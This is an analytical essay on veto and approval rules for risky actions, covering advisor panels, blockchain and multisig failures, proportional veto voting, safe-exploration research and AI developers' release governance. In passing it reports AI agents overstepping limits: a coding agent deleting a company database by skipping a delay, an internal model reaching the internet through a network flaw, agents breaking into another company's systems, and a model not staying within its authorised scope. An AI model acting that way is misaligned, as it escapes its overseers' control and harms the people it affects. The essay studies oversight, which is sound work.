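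The reviewer could instead decide each disputed case directly. Suppose the panel of three sends a proposal to an independent reviewer when exactly one advisor objects, and two objections still stop it. If the reviewer is as good as an honest advisor and makes independent errors, the results are:

| Third advisor | Bad actions allowed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.048% | 5.2% |
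| Always approves | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| Always rejects | 0.0125% | 27.1% |

This rule does well in all three cases. When one advisor rejects everything, plain unanimity blocks every deletion, but under this rule the reviewer in effect replaces that advisor. When one advisor approves everything, a 2-of-3 rule lets through 9.75% of bad deletions, more than 13 times as many as this rule does.

The reviewer is the weak point. About 22% of proposals need a review when all three advisors are honest, but 73% do when one advisor rejects everything. A reviewer with that workload will probably start approving proposals without looking, because of approval fatigue. If the reviewer approves everything, the arrangement becomes an ordinary 2-of-3 rule, so the company has to protect the reviewer, whether a person or a program, at least as well as the panel.

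### Silence, deputies and replacement

None of this helps much if an advisor is missing, because the company still has to choose whether silence counts as refusal or consent. If each advisor has a deputy, that choice matters much less often. If advisors and deputies each fail to answer 5% of the time, independently, an advisor and their deputy are both silent on only 0.25% of proposals. With silence counted as refusal, the panel blocks 27.6% of good deletions, compared with 37.5% without deputies. It allows slightly more bad ones, 0.012% instead of 0.011%, because silence stops fewer of them. An attacker can still disable an advisor to face the deputy instead, so the deputy has to be as hard to fool as the advisor.

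Permanently replacing an advisor requires a rule for who decides. If the other n − 1 advisors can expel a member, they can in effect override a veto by expelling whoever cast it. If a bare majority can do it, a hostile majority can expel every sound advisor and then approve whatever it likes. It is safer to remove members only for something anyone can verify, such as missing twenty votes in a row, and to take successors from a list drawn up beforehand.

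Ethereum treats transactions as final only when servers holding two-thirds of the deposited money have voted for them, so nothing becomes final if servers with more than a third go offline. Sigma Prime, a company that develops Ethereum software, says that an emergency mode called the *inactivity leak* begins after more than four *epochs* (periods of about 6.4 minutes) without finality. Absent servers then automatically lose part of their deposits, and with it part of their voting weight. According to Protos' *Ethereum beacon chain experiences inactivity leak*, this continues until the absent servers' share is small enough for finality to resume.

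If the servers still voting hold a share p of the deposits, they reach two-thirds of the remaining total once the absent servers' deposits have shrunk to p/(2(1 − p)) of their original size. The absent servers must lose a quarter of their deposits if the voting share starts at 60%, or half if it starts at 50%.

The leak started for the first time in May 2023. *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality* describes how some of the programs that run Ethereum servers, including Prysm and Teku, struggled to process valid but old votes on the evenings of 11 and 12 May. Prysm's developers told Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news outlet, that participation fell to 30.7% in one epoch, the lowest ever. On the second evening, Ethereum went nine epochs, nearly an hour, without finality.

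The evidence suggests that the missing votes came from nodes that were offline. imToken's *Ethereum Network Finality Delay Event Analysis Report* notes that servers went offline with overloaded processors, that the network didn't split into rival histories, and that nobody cast malicious votes. Enough nodes were missing to matter because they failed from a common cause, and the Prysm software alone ran on 37.6% of the voting nodes.

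The penalties came to about 28 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), or $0.27 per server. At 30.7% participation, the absent servers would have had to lose 78% of their deposits before the rest held the two-thirds share needed for finality. Finality must therefore have returned because the absent servers came back, so the incident is weak evidence of how well a long leak would work.

A long leak would also weaken safety. If the network split into two equal halves that couldn't reach each other, each half would treat the other as absent. Once each had cut the other's deposits by half, the two halves could finalize conflicting transactions. A company that drops unresponsive advisors takes the same risk whenever it can't tell whether they have left or someone has cut them off.

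### Shared wallets with no way back

Some groups can't replace a member. A *multi-signature wallet* holds cryptocurrency and pays out only if at least k of its n keyholders sign. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost over the wallet's lifetime, and losses are independent, the owners have a 14.3% chance of losing access to their money with a 3-of-3 wallet and a 0.7% chance with a 2-of-3 wallet. Leaving the money where it is isn't a safe default here, because owners who can't get enough signatures lose all of it.

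In the largest freeze to hit such wallets in 2017, the owners still had their keys. Wallets made by Parity Technologies relied on one shared program to make transfers. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* explains that Parity had left ownership of that program unclaimed. A user called devops199 claimed ownership and triggered the program's self-destruct function, after which the linked wallets could no longer send money. Finance Magnates, a trade publication, reported that 513,774 ETH was frozen and 587 users were affected. A month later, Hacking Distributed (2017), a computer security blog, valued the funds at $242 million.

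The user wrote "I accidentally killed it" and gained none of the money. Whether it was a mistake or sabotage, the owners were stuck, because even if every keyholder approved a payment, no code remained to carry it out. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2017) said that only a *hard fork*, a change to Ethereum's rules, could reactivate the program. Parity proposed letting people put new code where a deleted program had been. Hacking Distributed urged caution about this, and it would also weaken any arrangement that relied on a deleted program staying deleted.

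A wallet can include a recovery rule from the start. For example, a 3-of-3 wallet might accept two signatures after a year without activity. This is another (n − 1)-of-n rule with a delay, so a thief with two keys could take the funds once the year is up.

### Blocking power in proportion to size

The remedies so far apply to a yes-or-no decision about one action. When a group chooses among several options, it can use the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. This rule gives larger coalitions more vetoes. With n voters and m options, a coalition of t voters can veto ⌈mt/n⌉ − 1 options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A coalition blocks an option if its members all prefer every option in some set to it and have enough vetoes to eliminate everything outside that set. The core contains every option that no coalition blocks.

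*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) first gives an example with 100 people and three options. Sixty rank them a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. A majority vote picks a. Under the proportional rule, the forty have ⌈3 × 40/100⌉ − 1 = 1 veto, and they block a because they all prefer b and c to it. The whole group blocks c because everyone prefers b. The sixty prefer a to b, but to block b they would have to veto both b and c, and they also have only one veto. The core, which is the set of options that no group can block, therefore contains only b, which nobody ranks last. A minority of 33 would have had no veto, and a would have stayed in the core.

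Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option, so nobody can block everything. This depends on requiring objectors to agree on an option they prefer. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots (2025)* shows that without this condition, every option can be vetoed. For example, if one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, each can veto their last choice on their own, and together they can veto b because one prefers a and the other prefers c.

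The core doesn't protect a minority in a plain yes-or-no decision, because a coalition can then veto an option only if it has more than half the votes, which is majority rule. For the core to protect a minority, the deletion panel would need several plans to choose from, such as deleting the volume now, deleting it after making a copy, archiving it, or keeping it.

Three advisors choosing among four plans could each strike one and carry out the plan that remains. This follows a 1978 procedure by Mueller, described by Ianovski and Kondratev, that in effect gives each person one veto. A hostile advisor can remove one plan but can't prevent a decision. But a sound advisor also gets only one veto, so if two of the plans would destroy customer records and the other two advisors are hostile, they can strike both safe plans. The sound advisor can then block only one harmful plan, and the other is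 carried out. Whoever writes the list of plans therefore has much of the power over the outcome.

The order of striking can also change the result. In Ianovski and Kondratev's alternative, *veto by consumption*, all voters wear down their least favourite remaining options at the same speed until one is left. In *Regularizing the Veto Core*, Rossi (2026) lists wind farm siting and spent nuclear fuel management among the core's applications. Rossi also discusses variants that give more weight to options many voters rank highly, which moves power from minorities to the majority.

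Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, apply the core to statements written by AI. They start from the Habermas machine, a 2024 system that drafts statements a divided group might agree on and picks one with a voting rule that favours majorities. Under the core, 30% of the group could block a statement if they all preferred the same 70% of the possible statements to it. Because a language model can write endlessly many statements, Chooi and colleagues weight each by how often the model would produce it. If the model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%, even a small minority can block the insults, but it couldn't if the model mostly wrote insults.

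Their method samples statements from the model, then asks randomly chosen voters to strike their least favourite until one is left. By their formula, a worst-case guarantee of landing within 10 percentage points of the core with 95% confidence takes about 10,800 statements, and the first voter would have to pick their least favourite from all of them.

Much smaller samples worked in Chooi and colleagues' experiments, which used 100 simulated voters, 100 statements and six political topics. Each voting rule was given only 20 voters and 20 statements. They scored the winning statement by the share of voters they would have to ignore in each coalition before none could block it. On abortion, that share averaged 0.08% for veto by consumption and 1.1% for the Habermas machine's rule, a difference of about one voter in a hundred. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes averaged 8.7%,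 worse than a random pick at 6.1%.

Asking a language model to write the common-ground statement did much worse than veto by consumption when all the simulated voters were conservative. On abortion, the model's statements scored 28% when it knew only the topic and 11% when it had descriptions of the voters, against 0.1% for veto by consumption (lower is better). But GPT-5 mini both wrote the original statements and played the voters. The score also measures closeness to the core, which veto by consumption is designed to reach, so these results don't show whether real people would find the chosen statements easier to accept.

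## Can the cost of too much caution be bounded?

Even a panel with no hostile members blocks many good actions, and the company can estimate the loss in dollars. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed deletions are good, and each advisor independently blocks 10% of good deletions and approves 5% of bad ones. A single advisor blocks 90 good deletions and allows 5 bad ones, while three advisors who must all approve block about 244 good ones and allow 0.01 bad ones on average. The two extra advisors therefore block 154 more good deletions to stop about 5 more bad ones, or about 31 for each. If a good deletion saves $20, adding them is worthwhile only if a bad one costs more than about $620. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are bad, the extra advisors block about 340 good deletions for each bad one they stop, because there are fewer bad ones to stop.

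The average of 31 hides how fast the price rises:

| Advisors, all must approve | Good deletions blocked | Bad deletions allowed | Good deletions lost per bad one stopped by the last advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 171 | 0.25 | 17 |
| 3 | 244 | 0.0125 | 307 |
| 4 | 310 | 0.0006 | 5,525 |

Each added advisor blocks 18 times as many good deletions per bad deletion stopped as the one before. If a bad deletion loses 100 times what a good one saves, requiring two advisors to agree is better than requiring three, and requiring three is better than relying on one.

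### How rarely an agent can ask for help

Asking a mentor about doubtful cases keeps good actions from being rejected but takes up the mentor's time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how rarely an agent can ask and still stay safe. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's probability minus its own.

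For any agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps as runs get longer, Plaut and colleagues prove that there are worlds where the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An example with a million steps and 1,000 questions shows why:

1. Divide the possible situations into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which gives no clue about the other sections.
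2. The agent's questions leave at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess there, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps.
3. Each wrong action adds a risk of only about 1 in 40,000.
4. The chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

Two assumptions together rule this out. *Local generalisation* means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the situations. The world in the example already satisfies this assumption, so it isn't enough alone.

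The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of a class's complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which every combination of answers matches some policy in the class. For rules such as "delete if idle for more than x days", the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule deletes a volume idle for 10 days and keeps one idle for 20. In the 10,000-section world, any combination of answers is possible, so the dimension grows with the number of sections.

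An opponent could still force many mistakes by always presenting a volume whose idle time falls between the known cases. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume either that no small set of situations comes up too often, or that the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which limits how many mistakes any opponent can force.

Their agent works like this:

1. It keeps a list of candidate policies that closely approximates the whole class, and gives each a weight.
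2. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of each candidate that disagrees.
3. On the other steps, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes what that candidate would do.
4. It checks its record of earlier unfamiliar situations for a similar one where the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it acts. Otherwise it asks the mentor and adds the answer to the record.

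The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy. The similarity check limits the harm of each departure, because the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. The agent's regret is at most roughly the number of departures times the harm of each. As the planned run gets longer, both the regret and the share of steps spent asking the mentor approach zero. An agent planning a longer run requires closer similarity from the start. The agent can still inherit the mentor's mistakes.

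Avoiding catastrophe is not enough, since an agent could do that by never achieving anything. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that a similar agent also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor in the long run. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes their own choices throughout, so an agent that wrecks the database on its first day is marked down for every later day, even if it then does the best it can.

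The guarantee is weak in practice. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions with one feature and 530,000 with ten. As with the imitator's bound on questions, questions eventually become rare, but perhaps not soon enough to help. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from past records could reduce the number considerably, and they say the method isn't ready for practical use.

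It also needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations. If the agent compares volumes by name, a live volume renamed "old-test-copy" will look familiar, and the agent won't ask.

### Giving the agent an allowance for trying new things

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) limits how much an agent loses by being cautious, without using a mentor. In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. The paper adds a default option and requires the agent's total reward at every moment to be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned. Its example is a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level.

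Suppose the company's usual clean-up routine saves $100 a day, and α is 10%. Each day on the old routine adds $10 to an allowance. A day on a new routine that might save nothing uses up $90 of that allowance, so the company needs nine days on the old routine for each day it tries the new one. Once the evidence shows that the new routine saves at least $90 a day, the company can use it without limit.

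The algorithm picks the option with the best optimistic estimate, then uses pessimistic estimates to check whether taking that option could use up the allowance. The agent takes the default instead only when that could happen.

The agent's total shortfall against the best option has two parts. The first is about the same as it would be without the constraint and grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The constraint adds the second, which is proportional to KL/(αμ₀), where K is the number of alternatives, μ₀ is the default's average reward and L grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Halving α doubles the second part, but over time it becomes a negligible share of the total. Building up the whole allowance before trying anything is much worse, because it multiplies the shortfall by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 if α is 0.1 and the default earns half the maximum. Wu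 and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than theirs in the worst case.

Algorithms can be more cautious than the constraint requires. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that a related method often sticks to the default for a very long time before trying anything else. An idealised version did almost as well as an agent with no constraint, so most of the loss came from loose estimates of how much exploration the constraint allowed. Better statistics can tighten those estimates.

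An allowance suits losses that later gains can repay. Saving up enough to cover a bad deletion costing $5,000 would take more than 500 days, and no allowance covers a loss that ends the company. The guarantee is also harder to give when actions change what happens later. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it impossible to ensure that a learning agent never earns less than the default actually would have.

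### Choosing an error rate and calculating the refusals

A company can also fix the error rate it will accept and let data determine how often to refuse. *Conformal risk control* does this by calibrating a threshold on cases with known answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested it on language models that extract information and answer questions. Each answer has a reliability score, and the system gives only answers that score above the threshold:

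1. It starts with the strictest threshold and measures the error rate among the calibration answers that pass.
2. It adds a margin for luck, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of answers that passed and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.
3. If the sum is below the target, it tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

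With δ at 10% and 1,000 answers, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a 5% target allows an observed error rate of only 1.1%. A 1% target requires about 15,000 answers with no errors. A formula that accounts for how much the errors vary reduces that number to about 700.

If a model is wrong on a share μ of cases, and the company accepts an error rate of α among the answers it gives, the company must refuse at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases, and more if any refused answer would have been correct. In Kotte's tests, a large model had a 24% error rate when picking out names in text, so a 10% target meant refusing at least 15.6% of cases. For a small model with a 42% error rate, the minimum was 35.6%. A company can calculate this minimum before building anything, and if it is too high, only a better model or a looser target will lower it.

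The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. In the 16 tests where the model's error rate was above the target, the fixed threshold missed the target 14 times. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate phone apps and reports that the agents kept harmful actions within the chosen limit on data held back for testing. This is encouraging, but an agent working with a new kind of storage faces conditions closer to those in Kotte's tests, because its cases may differ from the calibration cases.

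A company that worries more about blocked work could instead calibrate its threshold on good deletions, to cap the share of them it blocks. It would then have to accept whatever share of bad deletions that threshold lets through.

### Saving unanimity for actions that can't be undone

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 proposed deletions can be reversed for 48 hours, 100 are permanent, and 90% of each kind are good. The company could require one advisor's approval for the reversible deletions and approval from all three for the permanent ones. It would then block about 105 good deletions, compared with 244 if it required unanimity for everything. On average, it would allow 4.5 bad reversible deletions and 0.001 bad permanent ones.

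The saving depends on someone noticing those 4.5 mistakes in time. If the company misses one in ten of them, it permanently loses 0.45 volumes per 1,000 proposals, far more than the 0.0125 it would lose if every proposal needed unanimous approval. Part of the time saved on approvals should therefore go into checking what the agent has done.

The system that carries out the deletion should decide which kind it is, because an agent could mislabel it or, as in the PocketOS incident, use a route that skips the 48-hour delay.

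*A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) describes a rule that many protocol-based fields apply to irreversible steps. Nobody may take the step until someone has verified a certain condition, even if the condition almost always holds and checking takes time. Under this rule, the deletion panel would need one successful test of restoring the backup, even when all three advisors think a backup probably exists.

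A company can often turn a permanent action into a reversible trial. It could disconnect a volume for a week before deleting it, and reconnect it if anything stops working. The trial also produces evidence that no advisor had, although a week won't reveal a volume that only the year-end accounts use. With a large batch, the company could try a random sample first. If 10% of the volumes are still needed, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

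### When doing nothing is dangerous

All these methods need a default that does little harm, and sometimes there isn't one. During the Cold War, American leaders wanted nuclear weapons that would always be ready, even after a surprise attack, and would never go off by accident or without permission. Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, credits Peter Feaver with naming this the *always/never dilemma*. If a launch needs the president's approval, an enemy can block it by killing the president.

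Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe one response, *pre-delegation*, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders had this authority. It kept the weapons usable if communications failed, but each commander needed the means to order a launch alone, and so could have ordered one without permission.

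Feaver and Geers find the case for delegating authority in advance stronger for defensive weapons, which have only a short time to work and may do less damage if misused. They also point out that it is hard to write conditions for situations nobody has imagined and to hand authority back during a crisis. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis risks unintended escalation. Winnefeld (2019) recommends an option to respond later instead of while under attack, which would make waiting less dangerous.

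A delayed security patch is a more ordinary case. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each day of using a known hole in the company's software, and a break-in would cost $500,000. The patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage that costs $20,000, and a rejected patch waits a week for another review. If the advisors judge patches as well as they judge deletions, unanimity costs about $17,000 per patch on average, and nearly all of that comes from the risk of a break-in while good patches wait. Letting any one of the three advisors approve the patch costs about $200 on average, because a bad patch does much less harm than a week's delay.

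The company can also create a safer default by letting any advisor switch off the vulnerable feature at once, a step that is easy to reverse, and then giving the panel time to examine the patch. Feaver and Geers similarly conclude that authority granted in advance suits cyber defence much better than counterattack. Defenders can isolate malicious code without knowing who sent it, but a counterattack could hit the wrong party.

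Time limits should depend on when the harm would start. If a disk will be full in six hours and moving files elsewhere takes two, the panel has four hours to decide about deleting them. If it hasn't decided by then, the system should move the files. This limit leads to a third action that the company has already judged acceptable, unlike a veto that simply expires.

An attacker who can fake an emergency can trigger any emergency action the company has approved in advance. These actions should therefore be ones the company can tolerate after a false alarm, such as turning off one feature for an hour, and the authority to take them should expire unless the panel renews it.

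## Who can veto an AI release or a dangerous action today?

A company that releases a dangerous AI model to the public has the deletion panel's problem on a larger scale, because it can't undo what people have already done with the model. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had written rules about who must agree before such a release. Nearly all the people with the final say work for the company or sit on its board. Both companies have also invited outside evaluators, who can examine and report but can't veto.

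### Anthropic's two approvals, or sometimes four

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide what the company may develop or release. Internal experts first draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The two then decide whether the assessment is adequate.

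This is formally a unanimity rule with n = 2, but the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If both must approve, a refusal by either should stop the release, though Anthropic doesn't state this. It also doesn't explain how it chooses or removes the officer, and a veto does little to restrain someone who can replace the person holding it. If each approver allows 5% of bad actions, as in the deletion panel example, two independent approvers together allow 0.25%. If the officer always defers to the chief executive, the rate is 5%.

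The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after the company's public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when *marginal risk analysis* plays a major role. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose much the same risk. Any company in a race can make that argument, so it makes sense to require four approvals instead of two in these cases. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role". If the chief executive and the officer do, they can avoid two vetoes by basing their decision on a different argument.

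Outside reviewers of a Risk Report can only comment. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, but this doesn't let it veto what Anthropic does next. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so a release may come first. Anthropic says it hopes to move the review earlier. It must arrange an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

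The board can also change the policy when the chief executive and the officer propose a change. The board has to consult the trust but doesn't need its consent, so the trust can't block a change that removes its veto.

### OpenAI's advisors, leadership and board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, separates advice from approval more sharply. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. In a May post, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

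The advisory group therefore has no veto. If it disagrees with the leadership, the leadership prevails unless the board committee steps in. The committee gained the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in 2024, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Because this is a power to delay rather than a required approval, the committee has to object, as a permanent member of the Security Council does, and it can object only if it learns about the problem in time.

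How often it will know is unclear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to reach the public. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which allows for decisions that reach neither.

Advisors also depend on the people who gather their evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report was right, the advisory group lost some of its independent information without any change to its formal role.

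### Copying a model and stopping one

Anyone who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that a developer sets in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers can use technical controls to enforce approval rules for access to weights, instead of relying on a promise. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) described plans to give nobody standing, high-privilege access to weights. Staff would get temporary access after giving a justification, responding to a prompt on a hardware security device and obtaining another employee's approval. Changes to production code would need review, and sensitive access would need *multi-party authorisation*, or approval from more than one person. Anthropic called these plans non-binding and did not say how many approvals would be needed or who could override a refusal.

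Two-person approval is meant to stop one dishonest insider, and it fails if two collude. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the threats that one of its model security standards had to withstand. Its 2026 policy recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. Developers of AI that can automate research should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the most access couldn't do much to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls that bind the chief executive too. Anthropic says it can't commit to such recommendations on its own.

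Stopping a model calls for the opposite rule, since a mistaken stop usually does little harm. After an internal model got limited internet access through a network flaw on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post. OpenAI put the control into the systems that run the models, so research projects don't each need their own off switch. Such a switch protects best if many people can use it without asking permission.

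Approvals matter when a training run restarts. OpenAI argued in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration. How well the documentation works as a check depends on who reads it and whether that person can refuse to let the run continue.

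### One approval skipped and one release shelved

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint safety board to review releases of OpenAI's most capable models. According to later press reports, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. If so, the board had no chance to veto the test, because Microsoft already had the model and its systems didn't require the board's approval to run it. The same weakness let the coding agent delete PocketOS's database.

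On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. At that level, the company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

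OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back to have more time to meet its safety standards. It attributes the decision to the company as a whole, so it isn't clear whether the advisory group objected, the leadership decided by itself or the board committee intervened. The case is good evidence that a developer can stop a valuable release without an outside veto. But the leadership may have agreed with its advisors, so the case is poor evidence that any particular internal veto works. A better test would be a release that the leadership wants and an advisor opposes.

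### What embedded evaluators can do

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff got company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors.

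METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's prior approval, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design, and METR can tell the public what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

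METR has the right to look and to publish, but not to stop a release. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. Those inspectors have similar access, but they report to an authority that can order the bank to stop, while METR reports to the public.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, with narrower terms:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice.
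- METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are.
- Goodfire is analysing the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) rightly treats this right to explain the limits on its work as essential. It lets readers distinguish between cases where the assessor found no problems and cases where it couldn't look.

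Critics say that the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that nobody has access to the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

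The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That omission matters more for vetoes than the missing messages do, because someone with that job could at least reveal that the leadership had overruled its advisors. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also objected that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also know how earlier negotiations over access went.

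An assessor who sees only what the company selects is in the same position as an advisor who reads only the agent's summary. Time limits have a similar effect. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The outside investigators had six days on site, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

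### The White House accord and the comparison with unanimity

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic says it promised to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It counts the November assessments towards that commitment. A company can keep a promise to be assessed and still release a model that its assessor thinks is unsafe.

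| Decision | Must approve | Can step in to stop it | Can only advise or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic release, ordinary case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No one named in the policy | Staff, outside reviewers, METR |
| Anthropic release that relies on marginal risk | The same two, plus the board and the trust | No one further | Staff, outside reviewers, METR |
| OpenAI release | Leadership | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Safety Advisory Group, four outside assessors |
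| Access to Anthropic's weights (2024 plan) | More than one person, number not given | Not described | Not described |

Anthropic's second row comes closest to a true unanimity rule, but all four approvers belong to the company's own governance. One sound advisor is guaranteed to be enough only if that advisor has a vote. METR has no vote, so a release could go ahead even if METR were right that the model was dangerous and everyone else were wrong. Publication may deter a company that fears customers, courts or regulators. It works best before the release, but these arrangements don't require the company to wait for it.

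Even if a company requires every advisor to approve a release, a 1-of-n rule still applies across companies, because any developer can release a dangerous capability that the others have held back. Suppose six developers each consider the same bad release and err independently. With the deletion panel's figures, the chance that at least one releases it is 1.5% if all six require two approvals. If one of them requires only one approval, the chance rises to 6.2%, and that developer accounts for about four-fifths of it.

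Anthropic and OpenAI both now consider what competitors do when deciding whether to hold back a model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current policy commits it to delay a highly capable model mainly when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Both companies are claiming that holding back isn't safe when only one company does it. That may be true,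 but it also lets each company justify a release by pointing to the others, and a company's own advisors can't easily check what its rivals would do.

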